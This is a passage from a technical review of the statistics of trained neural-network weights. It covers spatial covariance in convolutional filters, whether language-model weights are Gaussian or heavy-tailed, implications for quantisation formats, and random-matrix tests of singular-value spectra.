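Fortuin and colleagues found stronger evidence in ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with shortcut connections around its blocks, which they trained ten times on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Every layer showed spatial covariance, and it was stronger in later layers. To measure this, they fitted each layer with a covariance that decays smoothly with distance and recorded its length scale. That model allows only positive covariances, so it could not reproduce the negative ones they also observed.

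They also examined the whole weight matrix of the MNIST network's second layer, which has 64 rows and 576 columns (64 input channels times nine positions). The off-diagonal covariances had heavier tails than those of isotropic Gaussian weights, and the largest by far were between weights in the same filter. Only 2,304 of the 165,600 pairs (1.4%) share a filter, so these pairs can explain the heavy tail, just as neighbouring pixels can in the input layer of the fully connected network.

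### How much variance a smooth pattern carries

Suppose that a filter's nine weights have equal variance and that the correlation between them is exp(−distance), where adjacent positions are one unit apart. The uniform pattern, in which all nine weights are equal, then carries a share of the filter's variance equal to the mean of the 81 entries in the correlation matrix. Fortuin and colleagues later used this covariance as a prior.

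| Distance | Entries in the matrix | Correlation | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.368 | 8.83 |
| √2 | 16 | 0.243 | 3.89 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.135 | 1.62 |
| √5 | 16 | 0.107 | 1.71 |
| 2√2 | 4 | 0.059 | 0.24 |

The sum is 25.3, so the uniform pattern carries 31% of the variance. For isotropic weights only the diagonal contributes, so the share is 9/81, or 11%.

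The eigenvectors of the matrix divide the variance into nine patterns. The strongest is nearly uniform, slightly heavier in the centre, and carries 32% of the variance. A left-to-right gradient and a top-to-bottom gradient follow with 14% each. Together these three patterns carry 60%, compared with 33% for any three patterns in an isotropic filter. Although this covariance is fairly strong, the other six patterns carry the remaining 40%, so the filters would still look rough.

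### Surveys of trained filters

*CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), the largest collection of trained filters, shows how typical such concentration is. It contains 1.46 billion 3-by-3 filters from 21,436 layers of 647 publicly available models. The models cover 11 tasks and 71 training datasets, but 355 of the 647 are classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

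For each layer, Gavrikov and Keuper computed the share aᵢ of the variance carried by each of the nine principal components, which are the eigenvectors of S. They summarised the shares by their entropy, H = −Σ aᵢ log₁₀ aᵢ, which is zero if one component carries all the variance and log₁₀ 9, or 0.95, if all nine carry equal shares. The entropy averaged 0.69 over all layers and fell with depth from 0.75 to 0.5.

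An entropy of H is equivalent to 10^H equally strong patterns. That is about five patterns for an average layer, about three for the deepest layers, and more than seven for the worked example's exp(−distance) covariance, which has an entropy of 0.87. By this measure, typical trained filters are considerably farther from isotropy than the worked example.

Entropy can also be low without smoothness, if some positions have a larger variance than others or if a layer contains many scaled copies of a few filters. Gavrikov and Keuper found such copies in networks too large for their task, and the entropy was close to zero in the deep layers of some of their CIFAR-10 models. Covariance in ResNet-20 may therefore strengthen with depth partly because more filters are redundant. Models trained to resist small malicious changes to their input had higher entropy at every depth than ordinary ImageNet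 models.

The discriminators in generative adversarial networks, which learn to distinguish real images from generated ones, hardly departed from randomness. In these networks, the nine components had almost equal variance and roughly Gaussian coefficients, so training on images does not by itself guarantee strong spatial covariance. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a successful generator leaves the discriminator unable to reliably tell the two kinds of image apart by the end of training.

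In checkpoints of one small network, a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the smooth patterns came to dominate because the weak components shrank during training. The smooth patterns kept roughly their initial standard deviation.

Filters also differ in overall size. *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), an earlier survey of 391 models, found that the difference between a filter's smallest and largest weights tends to shrink with depth. Such a trend would appear under He initialisation even without training, because later layers usually have more input channels and so start with smaller weights. For their analyses of filter shape, Gavrikov and Keuper divided each filter by its largest absolute weight, which prevents a few large filters from dominating the result.

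### Large depthwise filters

A 3-by-3 filter is too small to show much of a spatial pattern, but some newer networks use larger filters in depthwise layers, which apply one filter to each channel separately and leave another layer to mix the channels. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) studied two such image classifiers in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, ConvMixer with filters of up to 15 by 15 and ConvNeXt with 7-by-7 filters. The covariance matrix of a 9-by-9 filter has 81 rows, one for each position in the filter. Each row can be reshaped into a 9-by-9 image that shows how the weight at that position covaries with the weights across the filter.

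These pictures often combined a positive patch that surrounded the reference position and moved with it, and a negative patch that stayed at the centre of the filter. Variances and covariances were largest near the centre. They were concentrated there in early layers and spread outward with depth. The overall variance of the filters also tended to rise with depth, except near the last layer.

Trockman and colleagues condensed the pattern into a formula, which they used to initialise new networks. Let z(p) = exp(−|p|²/2σ) be a bump at the filter's centre, where p is a position measured from the centre and σ sets the width. Away from the filter's edges, the covariance between positions p and q is

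½ [(z(p) + z(q)) z(p − q) − z(p) z(q)].

The first term is large when p and q are close together, and the second subtracts a fixed amount near the centre. With σ = π/2, a width that Trockman and colleagues use as an illustration, the correlation is about 0.55 between the centre and an adjacent position, and about −0.13 between the positions immediately left and right of the centre. A final adjustment, needed to make the matrix a valid covariance matrix, can change these values. One would expect negative correlation across the centre from filters that respond to edges, since these have positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other.

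A single correlation of −0.13 would be weak evidence, because a ConvMixer layer with 256 channels has only 256 depthwise filters, which gives chance correlations a standard deviation of 0.06. The pattern is more convincing because it is regular across 3,240 pairs of positions and across layers and architectures.

The covariance matrix may have an even simpler structure. Trockman and colleagues approximated it by a product of two factors, one for the vertical offset and one for the horizontal, both taken from the same 9-by-9 matrix. Filters drawn from this approximation worked slightly better as initial weights than filters drawn from the full covariance. In ConvMixers trained on ImageNet, however, the later layers had finer detail, including a checkerboard pattern that the formula does not contain.

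Trockman and colleagues believe that 3-by-3 filters have a fundamentally different structure than larger ones, because their formula worked poorly as an initialisation at that size. But Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, found similarities across sizes. They trained versions of VGG-11, an image classifier with eight ordinary convolutional layers, with filters of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7. From the second layer on, the leading eigenvectors of the spatial covariance looked alike at every depth and filter size, apart from a slight widening with depth. The layers differed mainly in their eigenvalues, which measure how much variance lies along each eigenvector. The two results are compatible if small filters share the eigenvectors of large ones but divide the variance among them differently.

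The same eigenvectors appeared in networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and even in one trained on ImageNet with random labels. Part of this agreement follows from symmetry. If the covariance matrix of a 3-by-3 filter does not change when the filter is rotated by 90 degrees or reflected, two of the matrix's nine eigenvectors are completely determined and the other seven are restricted. Any smooth covariance with these symmetries will have similar-looking eigenvectors, whatever produced it, so comparing the eigenvalues is more informative.

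### Why one Gaussian is not enough

A covariance matrix fully determines a zero-mean Gaussian, but trained filters can have the same covariance as a Gaussian and a very different distribution. For example, *Unveiling the Unseen* (2024) reports that millions of trained depthwise filters fall into a few main clusters, each resembling a difference of Gaussian bumps. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025) reduces the set to eight patterns and describes most trained filters as ax + b, where x is one of the eight, a is a scale and b is a constant added to every weight.

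Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, fitted smoothed derivatives to these eight patterns, which came from a version of ConvNeXt. One pattern is a Gaussian blob, one sharpens the image, and two are centred derivatives, one horizontal and one vertical. The other four are very fine derivatives centred about half a pixel from the middle. A reduced ConvNeXt classified ImageNet almost as accurately with the fitted shapes as with the learned filters.

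A Gaussian with the same covariance as a layer's filters can still produce different kinds of filters. Suppose half the filters in a layer are horizontal derivatives h and half are vertical derivatives v, each with a random sign, where h and v are orthogonal and of equal length. The covariance matrix is then ½(hh^T + vv^T). A Gaussian with this covariance produces filters of the form αh + βv, where α and β are independent normal numbers with equal variance, so each filter is a derivative in a random direction. Only 22% of the draws lie within ten degrees of the horizontal or vertical axis, although every original filter lies exactly on one of them. The covariance matrix does not capture the fact that the original filters never mix h and v, because the coefficients of h and v are uncorrelated in both cases.

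It is less clear how far the argument applies to ordinary 3-by-3 filters. Gavrikov and Keuper plotted the coefficients of pairs of principal components against each other. They found Gaussian-like clouds in some layers, and spikes, several separate clusters, or a concentration at zero in others. They attribute the irregular shapes mainly to redundant or nearly empty filters and regard the Gaussian-like clouds as the normal case. But the eight patterns come from depthwise networks that classify well, so discrete types there do not indicate failed training.

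### Structure between channels

Fortuin and colleagues found no evidence of correlations between channels, but they saw some low-rank patterns, which a few directions can explain, among the input weights of the MNIST network's second layer. Some low-rank structure is unavoidable because a 576-by-576 covariance matrix computed from 64 rows has a rank of at most 64. However, the comparison matrix from isotropic Gaussian weights had the same limit and looked smoother than the trained one.

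Because of permutation symmetry, a picture of the covariance matrix can't show most kinds of channel structure, and sampling noise can hide even strong structure that is obvious in the eigenvalues. Suppose a layer has 64 input and 64 output channels, and the weights at one filter position have variance 1 in every direction except one, which involves all 64 input channels equally and has variance 5. The extra variance of 4 is spread over all pairs of channels and changes each covariance by only 4/64, or about 0.06. With 64 output channels as samples, chance covariances have a standard deviation of 0.125, so no single pair looks unusual. But the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix would be about 6.25, well above the Marchenko–Pastur edge of 4.

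Guth and Ménard developed a way to compare channel structure between networks. They fixed the spatial filters so that training changed only the channel weights. They then passed the same images through two trained networks and found the rotation that best matched one network's channel activations to the other's. After applying this rotation to the next layer's weights, they compared the eigenvectors of the two channel covariance matrices. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, the leading eigenvectors agreed only after the rotation, which shows that channels covary in a reproducible way.

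To reduce the noise, they set all eigenvalues below the Marchenko–Pastur edge to zero and shrank the rest. In the example above, their formula turns the eigenvalue of 6.25 into 4, which is exactly the extra variance.

Channel structure also depended more on the task. Networks trained on true and on random labels shared the same spatial eigenvectors, but the similarity of their channel covariances was only about 0.2, where 1 is the value expected if the underlying covariance were the same. Guth and Ménard infer that most of the learning takes place along channels, which would mean that spatial structure, though easier to see in the weights, matters less for what the network has learned.

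Filters for different input channels can share a spatial pattern without any covariance between the channels. Haase and Amthor (2020), in *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions*, found that in VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50, many of the filters feeding the same output channel were copies of one 3-by-3 pattern, multiplied by different positive or negative factors. On average, one pattern per output channel explained about 50% of the variance of its filters. If the factors are independent with mean zero, weights from different input channels are uncorrelated. The shared patterns may not show up in the 9-by-9 matrix S either. If each output channel has its own randomly chosen pattern, the patterns average out and S looks isotropic.

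But ordinary spatial covariance probably accounts for part of the 50%. With 128 isotropic filters, the best single pattern explains about 17% of the variance by chance. With the exp(−distance) covariance, it would explain about 32% or slightly more, even if all output channels drew their filters from the same distribution, and the surveyed filters were more concentrated than that.

### How to separate space from channels

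No published study appears to have measured how much of a layer's total covariance is spatial and how much is across channels. Guth and Ménard say the relative importance of the two is unclear because an ordinary convolution mixes space and channels in one operation.

The sum of squared correlations can separate them because it does not depend on the order of the channels. If the 64 rows of the 64-by-576 matrix are treated as samples, the pairs of columns can be split into those that share an input channel, and so belong to the same grid of filter positions, and those from different input channels. Under the exp(−distance) covariance, the first group contributes about 295 to the sum, counting each pair twice. The second group contributes about 5,100 by chance alone. Real channel structure would add to this chance contribution, but so would unequal row variances. With the row variances of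 0.2 and 1.8 from the earlier example, the chance contribution rises by 64%, or nearly 3,300.

Random sign flips, the control for unequal scales, can also separate the channel and spatial parts of the covariance. Flipping the sign of each whole filter keeps its spatial pattern but removes covariance between input channels, while flipping each weight separately removes the spatial covariance as well. The drop in squared covariance from the trained matrix to the filter-flipped version measures the channel part, and the further drop to the weight-flipped version measures the spatial part. Averaging over many flips would make both estimates more precise. This method would still miss the shared patterns of Haase and Amthor, because flipping the filters does not change them.

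More samples would also help. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) describes training fully connected layers from thousands of random seeds and computing the covariance between every pair of weights, within and between two layers. The same design would work for a small convolutional network. Because of permutation symmetry, researchers would have to match the hidden channels across seeds before computing the covariances, as Guth and Ménard did.

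### Reshaping changes the singular values

Singular values are defined for matrices, so computing them for a convolutional tensor requires choosing how to reshape it. The table compares four choices for two layers, each with 64 input and 64 output channels. In the isotropic layer, all weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1. In the other layer, each filter repeats a single Gaussian draw nine times, which makes the spatial covariance as strong as possible, and the channels are independent. The ranges are limits for large matrices, and the last row assumes a large image.

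| Matrix | Singular values, isotropic filters | Singular values, uniform filters |
|---|---|---|
| One row per filter (4,096 by 9) | 61 to 67 | one of about 192, eight of 0 |
| One row per output channel (64 by 576) | 16 to 32 | 0 to 48 |
| One filter position only (64 by 64) | 0 to 16 | 0 to 16 |
| Whole-image matrix | 0 to 48 | 0 to 144 |

The first matrix shows the spatial covariance most clearly, and the third cannot show it. Examining each filter position separately would show perfect agreement with the Marchenko–Pastur law in both layers.

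In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of writing a convolutional layer as a matrix, using a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The first matrix has one row per output channel. The second, the whole-image matrix, maps all the input pixels to all the output pixels, so it contains a shifted copy of each filter for every output pixel. For the second convolutional layer, the matrix with one row per output channel has 64 singular values, while the whole-image matrix has about 3.2 million.

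The choice of matrix even affects which layers have heavy-tailed spectra. Praggastis and colleagues fitted a power law to the squared singular values, where a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The matrix with one row per output channel had the heavier tail in layers 2 to 6, and the whole-image matrix did in layers 7 to 13. In layer 2, the exponent was 1.66 for the first matrix and 4.63 for the second. In layer 13, the exponents were 4.02 and 1.75.

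Praggastis and colleagues prefer a matrix with one row per output channel, because each row then acts on one patch of the image, just as the convolution does. They also object to earlier work that analysed small slices of the tensor, because each slice has too few singular values to fit the tail accurately. The whole-image matrix instead measures how much the layer can amplify an entire image. A reported spectrum for a convolutional layer therefore means little unless the reshaping is stated, and the random matrix used for comparison has to be reshaped the same way.

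## The distribution of individual weights, from small image networks to language models

Reshaping a layer's weight tensor changes its singular values but not the individual weights, so their marginal distribution stays the same. Researchers still disagree about the shape of this distribution. In most language models, the feed-forward weights are close to Gaussian in the middle of the distribution, where nearly all weights lie, but extreme weights are more common than in a Gaussian. Whether a researcher concludes that the weights are Gaussian depends on which part of the distribution they measure and whether they pool weights that differ in scale.

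### Small image networks

The question dates back at least to *Do Backpropagation trained neural networks have normal weight distributions?* (Bellido and Fiesler, 1993). Fortuin and colleagues made Q-Q plots of the weights in one layer of their fully connected MNIST network and one layer of their convolutional one. In both layers, the tails were heavier than a Gaussian's, and a Laplace distribution was a reasonably good approximation. They also fitted a Student-t distribution to each layer of a ResNet-20. The degrees of freedom ν were small in the early layers but much larger in the later ones, so the weights there were nearly Gaussian.

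Fortuin and colleagues suggest that heavy tails come from localised receptive fields. A unit that responds to one small part of the image has a few large weights there and many weights near zero elsewhere. If a tenth of a unit's weights are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the rest are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, their combined kurtosis is about 25, compared with 3 for a single Gaussian. Fortuin and colleagues expect receptive fields to be larger and the effect weaker in deeper layers.

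This explanation fits the input layer of a fully connected network better than ResNet-20, where filters in every layer have only nine positions. Differences in magnitude between filters would have the same effect on the histogram, and SGD noise is another possible cause.

*Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) examines weight magnitudes in small networks, each divided by the largest magnitude in its network. Even among these small networks, no single family of distributions describes the weights. The best fits were a truncated normal and a truncated Pareto, which is a power law between two limits.

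A layer can also look Gaussian because training hardly moved its weights. Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) trained networks with two hidden ReLU layers on three classification tasks and found that successful training with SGD left the weights close to their initial values. But this doesn't fully explain the Gaussian shape in language models, since some keep it even though their weights have moved a long way.

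### Student-t fits to thirty networks

The broadest survey, *Learning from Students* (Dotzel, Chen and colleagues, 2024), fitted a normal and a Student-t distribution to the weights of each layer in about 30 networks and compared the two fits by their Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance. This distance is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the share of weights below a threshold and the share that the fitted distribution predicts. The table gives the average ν for some of the networks. The last column shows how many percentage points closer the Student-t came than the normal, so a negative value means that the normal fitted better.

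| Model | Type | Average ν | Advantage of Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1B | language | 6.68 | 4.0 |
| BLOOM-560M | language | 5.87 | 2.0 |
| BLOOM-7B | language | 10.13 | −1.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | language | 6.78 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | language | 1.66 | 4.9 |
| BERT | language | 13.13 | −6.9 |
| ResNet-50 | image | 2.95 | 5.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | image | 1.96 | 11.0 |

Dotzel and colleagues conclude that the weights of most networks follow a Student-t distribution, and they treat weights with ν above roughly 10 as normally distributed. Most of the image networks had a smaller ν than most of the language models, so size alone does not explain the differences between studies.

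The individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. The Student-t approaches the normal as ν grows, so the closest Student-t cannot be farther from the data than the closest normal. The negative values therefore show that the fits did not minimise the KS distance, and BERT's −6.9 is larger in magnitude than most of the positive differences. The published row for Falcon-7B also repeats all the figures for BLOOM-560M, including those for activations, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

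The value for Mistral-7B is also hard to accept. With ν below 2, the fitted distribution has infinite variance, but the weights in a finite matrix always have finite variance, so the fit can't describe the far tail literally. The fit also conflicts with a later measurement of the middle of the distribution.

### Studies that find Gaussian weights

Si, Jiang and Shen (2025), in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, studied nine language, vision and multimodal models and reached the opposite conclusion, that the weights are Gaussian. For each matrix, they discarded the weights more than three standard deviations from the mean and computed the kurtosis of the rest. The averages for the nine models ranged from 2.83 to 3.33, which they took as evidence for their conclusion because a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3.

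But once the tails are removed, the kurtosis should be compared with 2.83, the value for a Gaussian cut off at three standard deviations, rather than with 3. Eight of the nine models were above that, at 3.02 or more. LLaMA-7B had 49 weights in 10,000 discarded and ConvNeXt-xlarge had 82, whereas a Gaussian has 27 in 10,000 beyond three standard deviations. A Student-t distribution has about 49 when ν is 20 and 73 when ν is 10, so these tails are only moderately heavier than Gaussian.

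The ninth model, LLaVA-NeXT, matched a Gaussian exactly on both measures in every layer. Freshly initialised weights would give the same result, so the trained weights may not have loaded correctly.

Kaushal, Vaidhya and colleagues (2024), in *Spectra*, also treated trained weights as Gaussian, based on histogram fits for language models with 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They found that the entropy of the fitted Gaussian fell as the models grew. Because that entropy depends only on the standard deviation, the trend means that larger models have smaller weights, but it is not evidence about the shape of the distribution.

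*WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) compared matrix types within a transformer. An attention layer uses query and key matrices to decide which earlier words to draw on, and value and output matrices to carry the information across. In Llama-2-7B, the value, output and feed-forward matrices of every layer had a KS distance of less than 1% from the best-fitting Gaussian. A Gaussian fitted each of these types better than a Laplace distribution did in at least 30 of the 32 layers. Query and key matrices had slightly heavier tails, and a Laplace distribution fitted the key matrices better in about half the layers. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern.

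*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) found a similar division across a wider range of models. Ding discarded the smallest and largest 10% of the weight magnitudes in each matrix and fitted a Weibull distribution, a flexible family for positive numbers, to the remaining 80%. The fitted shape parameter is about 1.20 for Gaussian weights and exactly 1 for Laplace weights. In 12 language models from seven families, the median shape parameter for feed-forward matrices was between 1.186 and 1.204. For query and key matrices, it was typically about 0.07 below the Gaussian value, roughly a third of the way to the Laplace value.

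Ding's models included five from the Pythia family, whose developers also released the initial weights. During training, the feed-forward and attention-output matrices moved far from their initial values and changed direction, but the shape of their weight distributions stayed near the Gaussian value. A lack of change during training therefore can't explain their near-Gaussian shape.

Mistral-7B was also among the 12 models. A Student-t distribution with ν = 2 would give a Weibull shape of only about 1.04, so Dotzel and colleagues' average of 1.66 can't describe the same feed-forward matrices. Ding's method ignores the extremes, so the disagreement must come from the bulk of the weights. Ding's result is more plausible because its range across all 12 models is narrow.

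### What the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance misses

Moving one weight in 10,000 changes the share of weights below any threshold by at most 0.01 percentage points, however far the weight moves. The KS distance therefore depends almost entirely on the centre of the distribution. Kurtosis depends heavily on the extremes because it raises each weight's deviation from the mean to the fourth power.

The table compares four sets of weights with a Gaussian. The first KS column uses a Gaussian with the same variance as the weights, and the second uses the closest zero-mean Gaussian. The last column gives the expected number of weights beyond six standard deviations in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. A Gaussian matrix of that size would usually have none.

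| Weights | KS distance, same variance | KS distance, closest Gaussian | Kurtosis | Weights beyond 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student-t, ν = 7 | 2.5% | 0.9% | 5.0 | 3,300 |
| Laplace | 6.2% | 2.8% | 6.0 | 3,500 |
| Gaussian rows, half with variance 0.2 and half with 1.8 | 6.6% | 3.1% | 4.9 | 65 |
| Gaussian, but one weight in 10,000 has size 20σ | 0.5% | 0.005% | 17.6 | 1,700 |

The last row has by far the largest kurtosis and the smallest KS distance. About 1,700 of its weights are 20 times the standard deviation σ of the others, but the matrix would still pass a 1% test with either reference Gaussian.

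The first row may explain why two studies of Llama-2-7B disagree. Dotzel and colleagues found an average ν of 6.78 and a normal fit 2.5 points worse than the Student-t fit. The table gives almost exactly this gap for ν = 7 and a Gaussian of equal variance. The same distribution is only 0.9% from the closest Gaussian, within the 1% that Lifar and colleagues describe as a near-perfect fit. The two results are compatible if Dotzel and colleagues matched the variance and Lifar and colleagues chose the closest Gaussian. If both matched the variance, a distance below 1% would require a ν of about 15 or more, and the studies would contradict each other.

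The heavier tails of the query and key matrices can't account for the difference. These are only two of the seven matrices in each layer, so to raise the average to 2.5 points, they would have to be about as far from Gaussian as a Laplace distribution is. But Lifar and colleagues found a much smaller departure.

Measures that emphasize the tails also show larger departures. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) reports kurtosis between 3.7 and 9.1 across matrix types in the Qwen family. *Distribution-Aware Companding Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the sizes of weights of equal rank, as a Q-Q plot does, in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In one count of 192 matrices, the logistic distribution fitted best for 109, the normal for 77 and the Laplace for 6. The logistic has a kurtosis of 4.2, between the normal's 3 and the Laplace's 6.

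These results are consistent with Ding's, which covered 12 models, including three from the Qwen family. Ding observed that the middle of the weight distribution in feed-forward, value and output matrices stays near its initial shape during training, while isolated weights move far into the tail.

### Pooling weights of different scale

The table's third row contains only Gaussian weights. Its histogram has heavy tails because half the rows have a larger variance than the other half. If each group of weights is Gaussian with its own variance, the kurtosis of all the weights together is

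3 (1 + c²),

where c is the standard deviation of the variances divided by their mean. The same differences in scale between columns also make the covariances heavy-tailed, as described earlier.

Fortuin and colleagues note that the Student-t distribution is itself a mixture of Gaussians whose variances follow an inverse-gamma distribution. For ν = 7, the mixture has c = 0.82. A good Student-t fit to a whole matrix therefore can't show whether each weight comes from a heavy-tailed distribution or the rows are Gaussian with different scales.

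The spread of row scales described earlier for the key matrices of small transformers would raise the kurtosis to about 3.7 even if the weights in every row were Gaussian. Differences in row scale may therefore explain part of the heavier tails in key matrices.

If just two rows in 10,000 have weights ten times larger than the rest, the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 8.7. In Qwen3-8B, Lifar and colleagues found two rows with abnormally large norms in the feed-forward matrices of layer 6 and another two in layer 16. Setting these rows to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by less than 0.01, so extreme weights are not necessarily important to the model.

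Pooling weights from different matrices adds another source of unequal scale. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) examines the pooled weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their histogram looked normal, but their kurtosis indicated much heavier tails than a Gaussian's, and a Laplace distribution fitted them well. Lifar and colleagues analysed each matrix of the closely related Llama-3-8B separately and found that the feed-forward weights were consistently Gaussian.

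Si and colleagues argue that a Gaussian histogram means all the weights have the same distribution, because pooling weights with different variances would not produce one. However, moderate differences in variance barely change the histogram's shape. With c = 0.2, the kurtosis is only 3.12, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, and cutting off the tails makes the difference even smaller.

### Why number formats depend on the answer

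Many of these measurements come from work on quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. A four-bit format has only 16 possible values. A group of weights shares a scale factor, and the program rounds each weight to the nearest of the 16 values multiplied by that factor. The error is smallest when the values are dense where weights are common, so the designer has to assume a distribution. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) points out that the true distribution after training is unknown. The designer can choose a family such as the Student-t and search for the scale and degrees of freedom ν that give the least error.

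The NF4 format is designed for normally distributed weights. Its values are evenly spaced quantiles of a normal distribution, chosen so that about equally many weights round to each, and then rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Dotzel and colleagues built SF4 the same way from a Student-t distribution with ν = 5. The t distribution's heavier tails push the outermost value outward, so after rescaling the others lie closer to zero. The smallest positive value is 0.080 in NF4 and 0.066 in SF4, and the second-largest is 0.72 and 0.66, respectively.

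They tested both formats on LAMBADA, a task in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Without further calibration, SF4 was more accurate in six of seven language models. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy was 71.20% with NF4 and 71.96% with SF4, compared with 73.92% for the uncompressed model. But SF4 also improved accuracy in BLOOM-7B, whose weights fitted a normal distribution better, and reduced it only in Phi-2. A format's accuracy is therefore only indirect evidence about the distribution of the weights.

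Extreme weights increase quantization error most when the largest weight in a group sets the scale. In a group of 64 Gaussian weights, the largest is typically about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, and NF4 rounds fewer than one weight in ten to zero. If one weight is instead 20 standard deviations from zero, the gaps between quantized values become eight times wider and about 60% of the weights round to zero. A matrix with a KS distance of 0.5% can contain many such groups.

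Lifar and colleagues avoid this problem with entropy coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. A few extreme weights then need extra bits but don't make the grid coarser for the rest. Their method depends much more on the centre of the distribution being Gaussian than on the tails being Gaussian. The KS distance is therefore a suitable test for their method, but not for a format scaled to the largest weight.

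Another solution is to change the weights. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) describes the raw weights of language models as far from Gaussian, with outliers concentrated in a few channels. It assumes approximately Gaussian weights only after a preprocessing step spreads out the outliers. A common method is to rotate the weight matrix by multiplying it by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 before scaling. Each new weight is then a scaled sum of many old weights with different signs, so it is roughly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* reports that this rotation lowered the kurtosis for every type of matrix in the Qwen models.

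### Gaussian weights can be strongly correlated

A rotation of this kind changes the distribution of individual weights but not the singular values, because a scaled Hadamard matrix is orthogonal. A trained matrix with large outliers in its spectrum keeps them after rotation, even when the histogram of its weights becomes indistinguishable from a Gaussian, so the histogram gives almost no information about the spectrum.

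Si and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trained weights are independent and identically distributed, like Gaussian noise. They take approximate independence from earlier work and combine it with their histograms, which can't test for independence. The earlier matrix with 50 correlated pairs of columns, for example, would have the same histogram as a matrix of independent Gaussian weights.

In Fortuin and colleagues' trained ResNet-20, the later layers had a more Gaussian distribution of individual weights than the early layers, but stronger correlations between neighbouring positions in a filter.

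## Which singular values change when a network is trained

The singular values of a weight matrix reflect correlations between weights, which a histogram of individual weights does not show. In trained image classifiers, most singular values still look like those of a random matrix, and the clearest changes are among the largest. Transformers depart further from randomness, and in some of their matrices the smallest singular values change too. Any count of the changed values is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of the noise that remains in the trained weights.

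### Four tests of the bulk

Thamm and colleagues compared trained matrices with four predictions of random matrix theory. Their main example was the classifier described earlier, with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. It correctly labelled every training image and 54.7% of the test images. They also examined a version with 1,024 units in its first hidden layer, a small convolutional network, and the published weights of AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19, three large classifiers trained on ImageNet.

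The first prediction is the density of the singular values, which the Marchenko–Pastur law gives with no free parameters for an untrained matrix. For a trained matrix, Thamm and colleagues set the lower end of the law at the smallest singular value, then fitted the upper end and the variance separately. This modified law has one more parameter than the strict one and can describe part of the spectrum without having to describe all of it. In the second hidden layer of the 512-unit network, the bulk followed the modified law with nearly the same parameters as before training. Some larger singular values lay beyond the bulk, where the untrained matrix had none. The good fit is only moderate evidence of randomness, because a curve with an adjustable edge and width can fit many smooth distributions.

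The second prediction concerns the gaps between neighbouring singular values. To study them separately from the density, Thamm and colleagues first "unfolded" the spectrum, which means rescaling it so that the average gap is 1 everywhere. The singular values of a random matrix repel each other, and their gaps s closely follow a formula called the Wigner surmise:

P(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4).

Under this formula, only 0.8% of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average, compared with 9.5% if the singular values were independent. Thamm and colleagues applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to 22 trained weight matrices from eight networks and found no significant departure from the surmise in any of them. They also fitted a more general formula with a repulsion parameter β, which is 0 for independent values and 1 for the surmise. The table lists the results by layer for six of the networks.

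| Network | p-values | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| 512 units, first run | 0.35, 0.40, 0.81 | 0.79, 1.01, 1.04 |
| 1,024 units | 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.94, 0.91, 1.03 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| AlexNet | 0.67, 0.23, 0.16 | 0.96, 0.95, 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.92, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.99, 0.92, 0.92 |
| VGG19 | 0.38, 0.65, 0.56 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 |

With the 511 gaps of a 512-by-512 matrix, the test can detect a difference of about six percentage points in the cumulative distribution. Independent singular values would differ from the surmise by up to 22 points, so the test rules them out, but it could miss smaller departures. Of the 22 fitted values of β, 18 are below 1. The published fits include no untrained matrices, so this slight shift may come from the fitting procedure rather than from training.

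The third prediction, the number variance, covers longer stretches of the spectrum. One counts the unfolded singular values in many intervals of length l and computes the variance of the count. For a random matrix, it is approximately

(2/π²) [ln(2πl) + 0.577 + 1 − π²/8].

The number of singular values in an interval that contains ten on average then has a variance of about 0.9, compared with 10 for independent values. In the trained networks, the variance grew logarithmically with interval length, as the formula predicts, and stayed close to its value before training. The agreement was best in AlexNet and VGG19, which have the largest matrices. This test is more sensitive than the test of single gaps, but it breaks down for intervals much longer than 15 singular values, because unfolding requires a smoothed density, which Thamm and colleagues computed over windows of that size.

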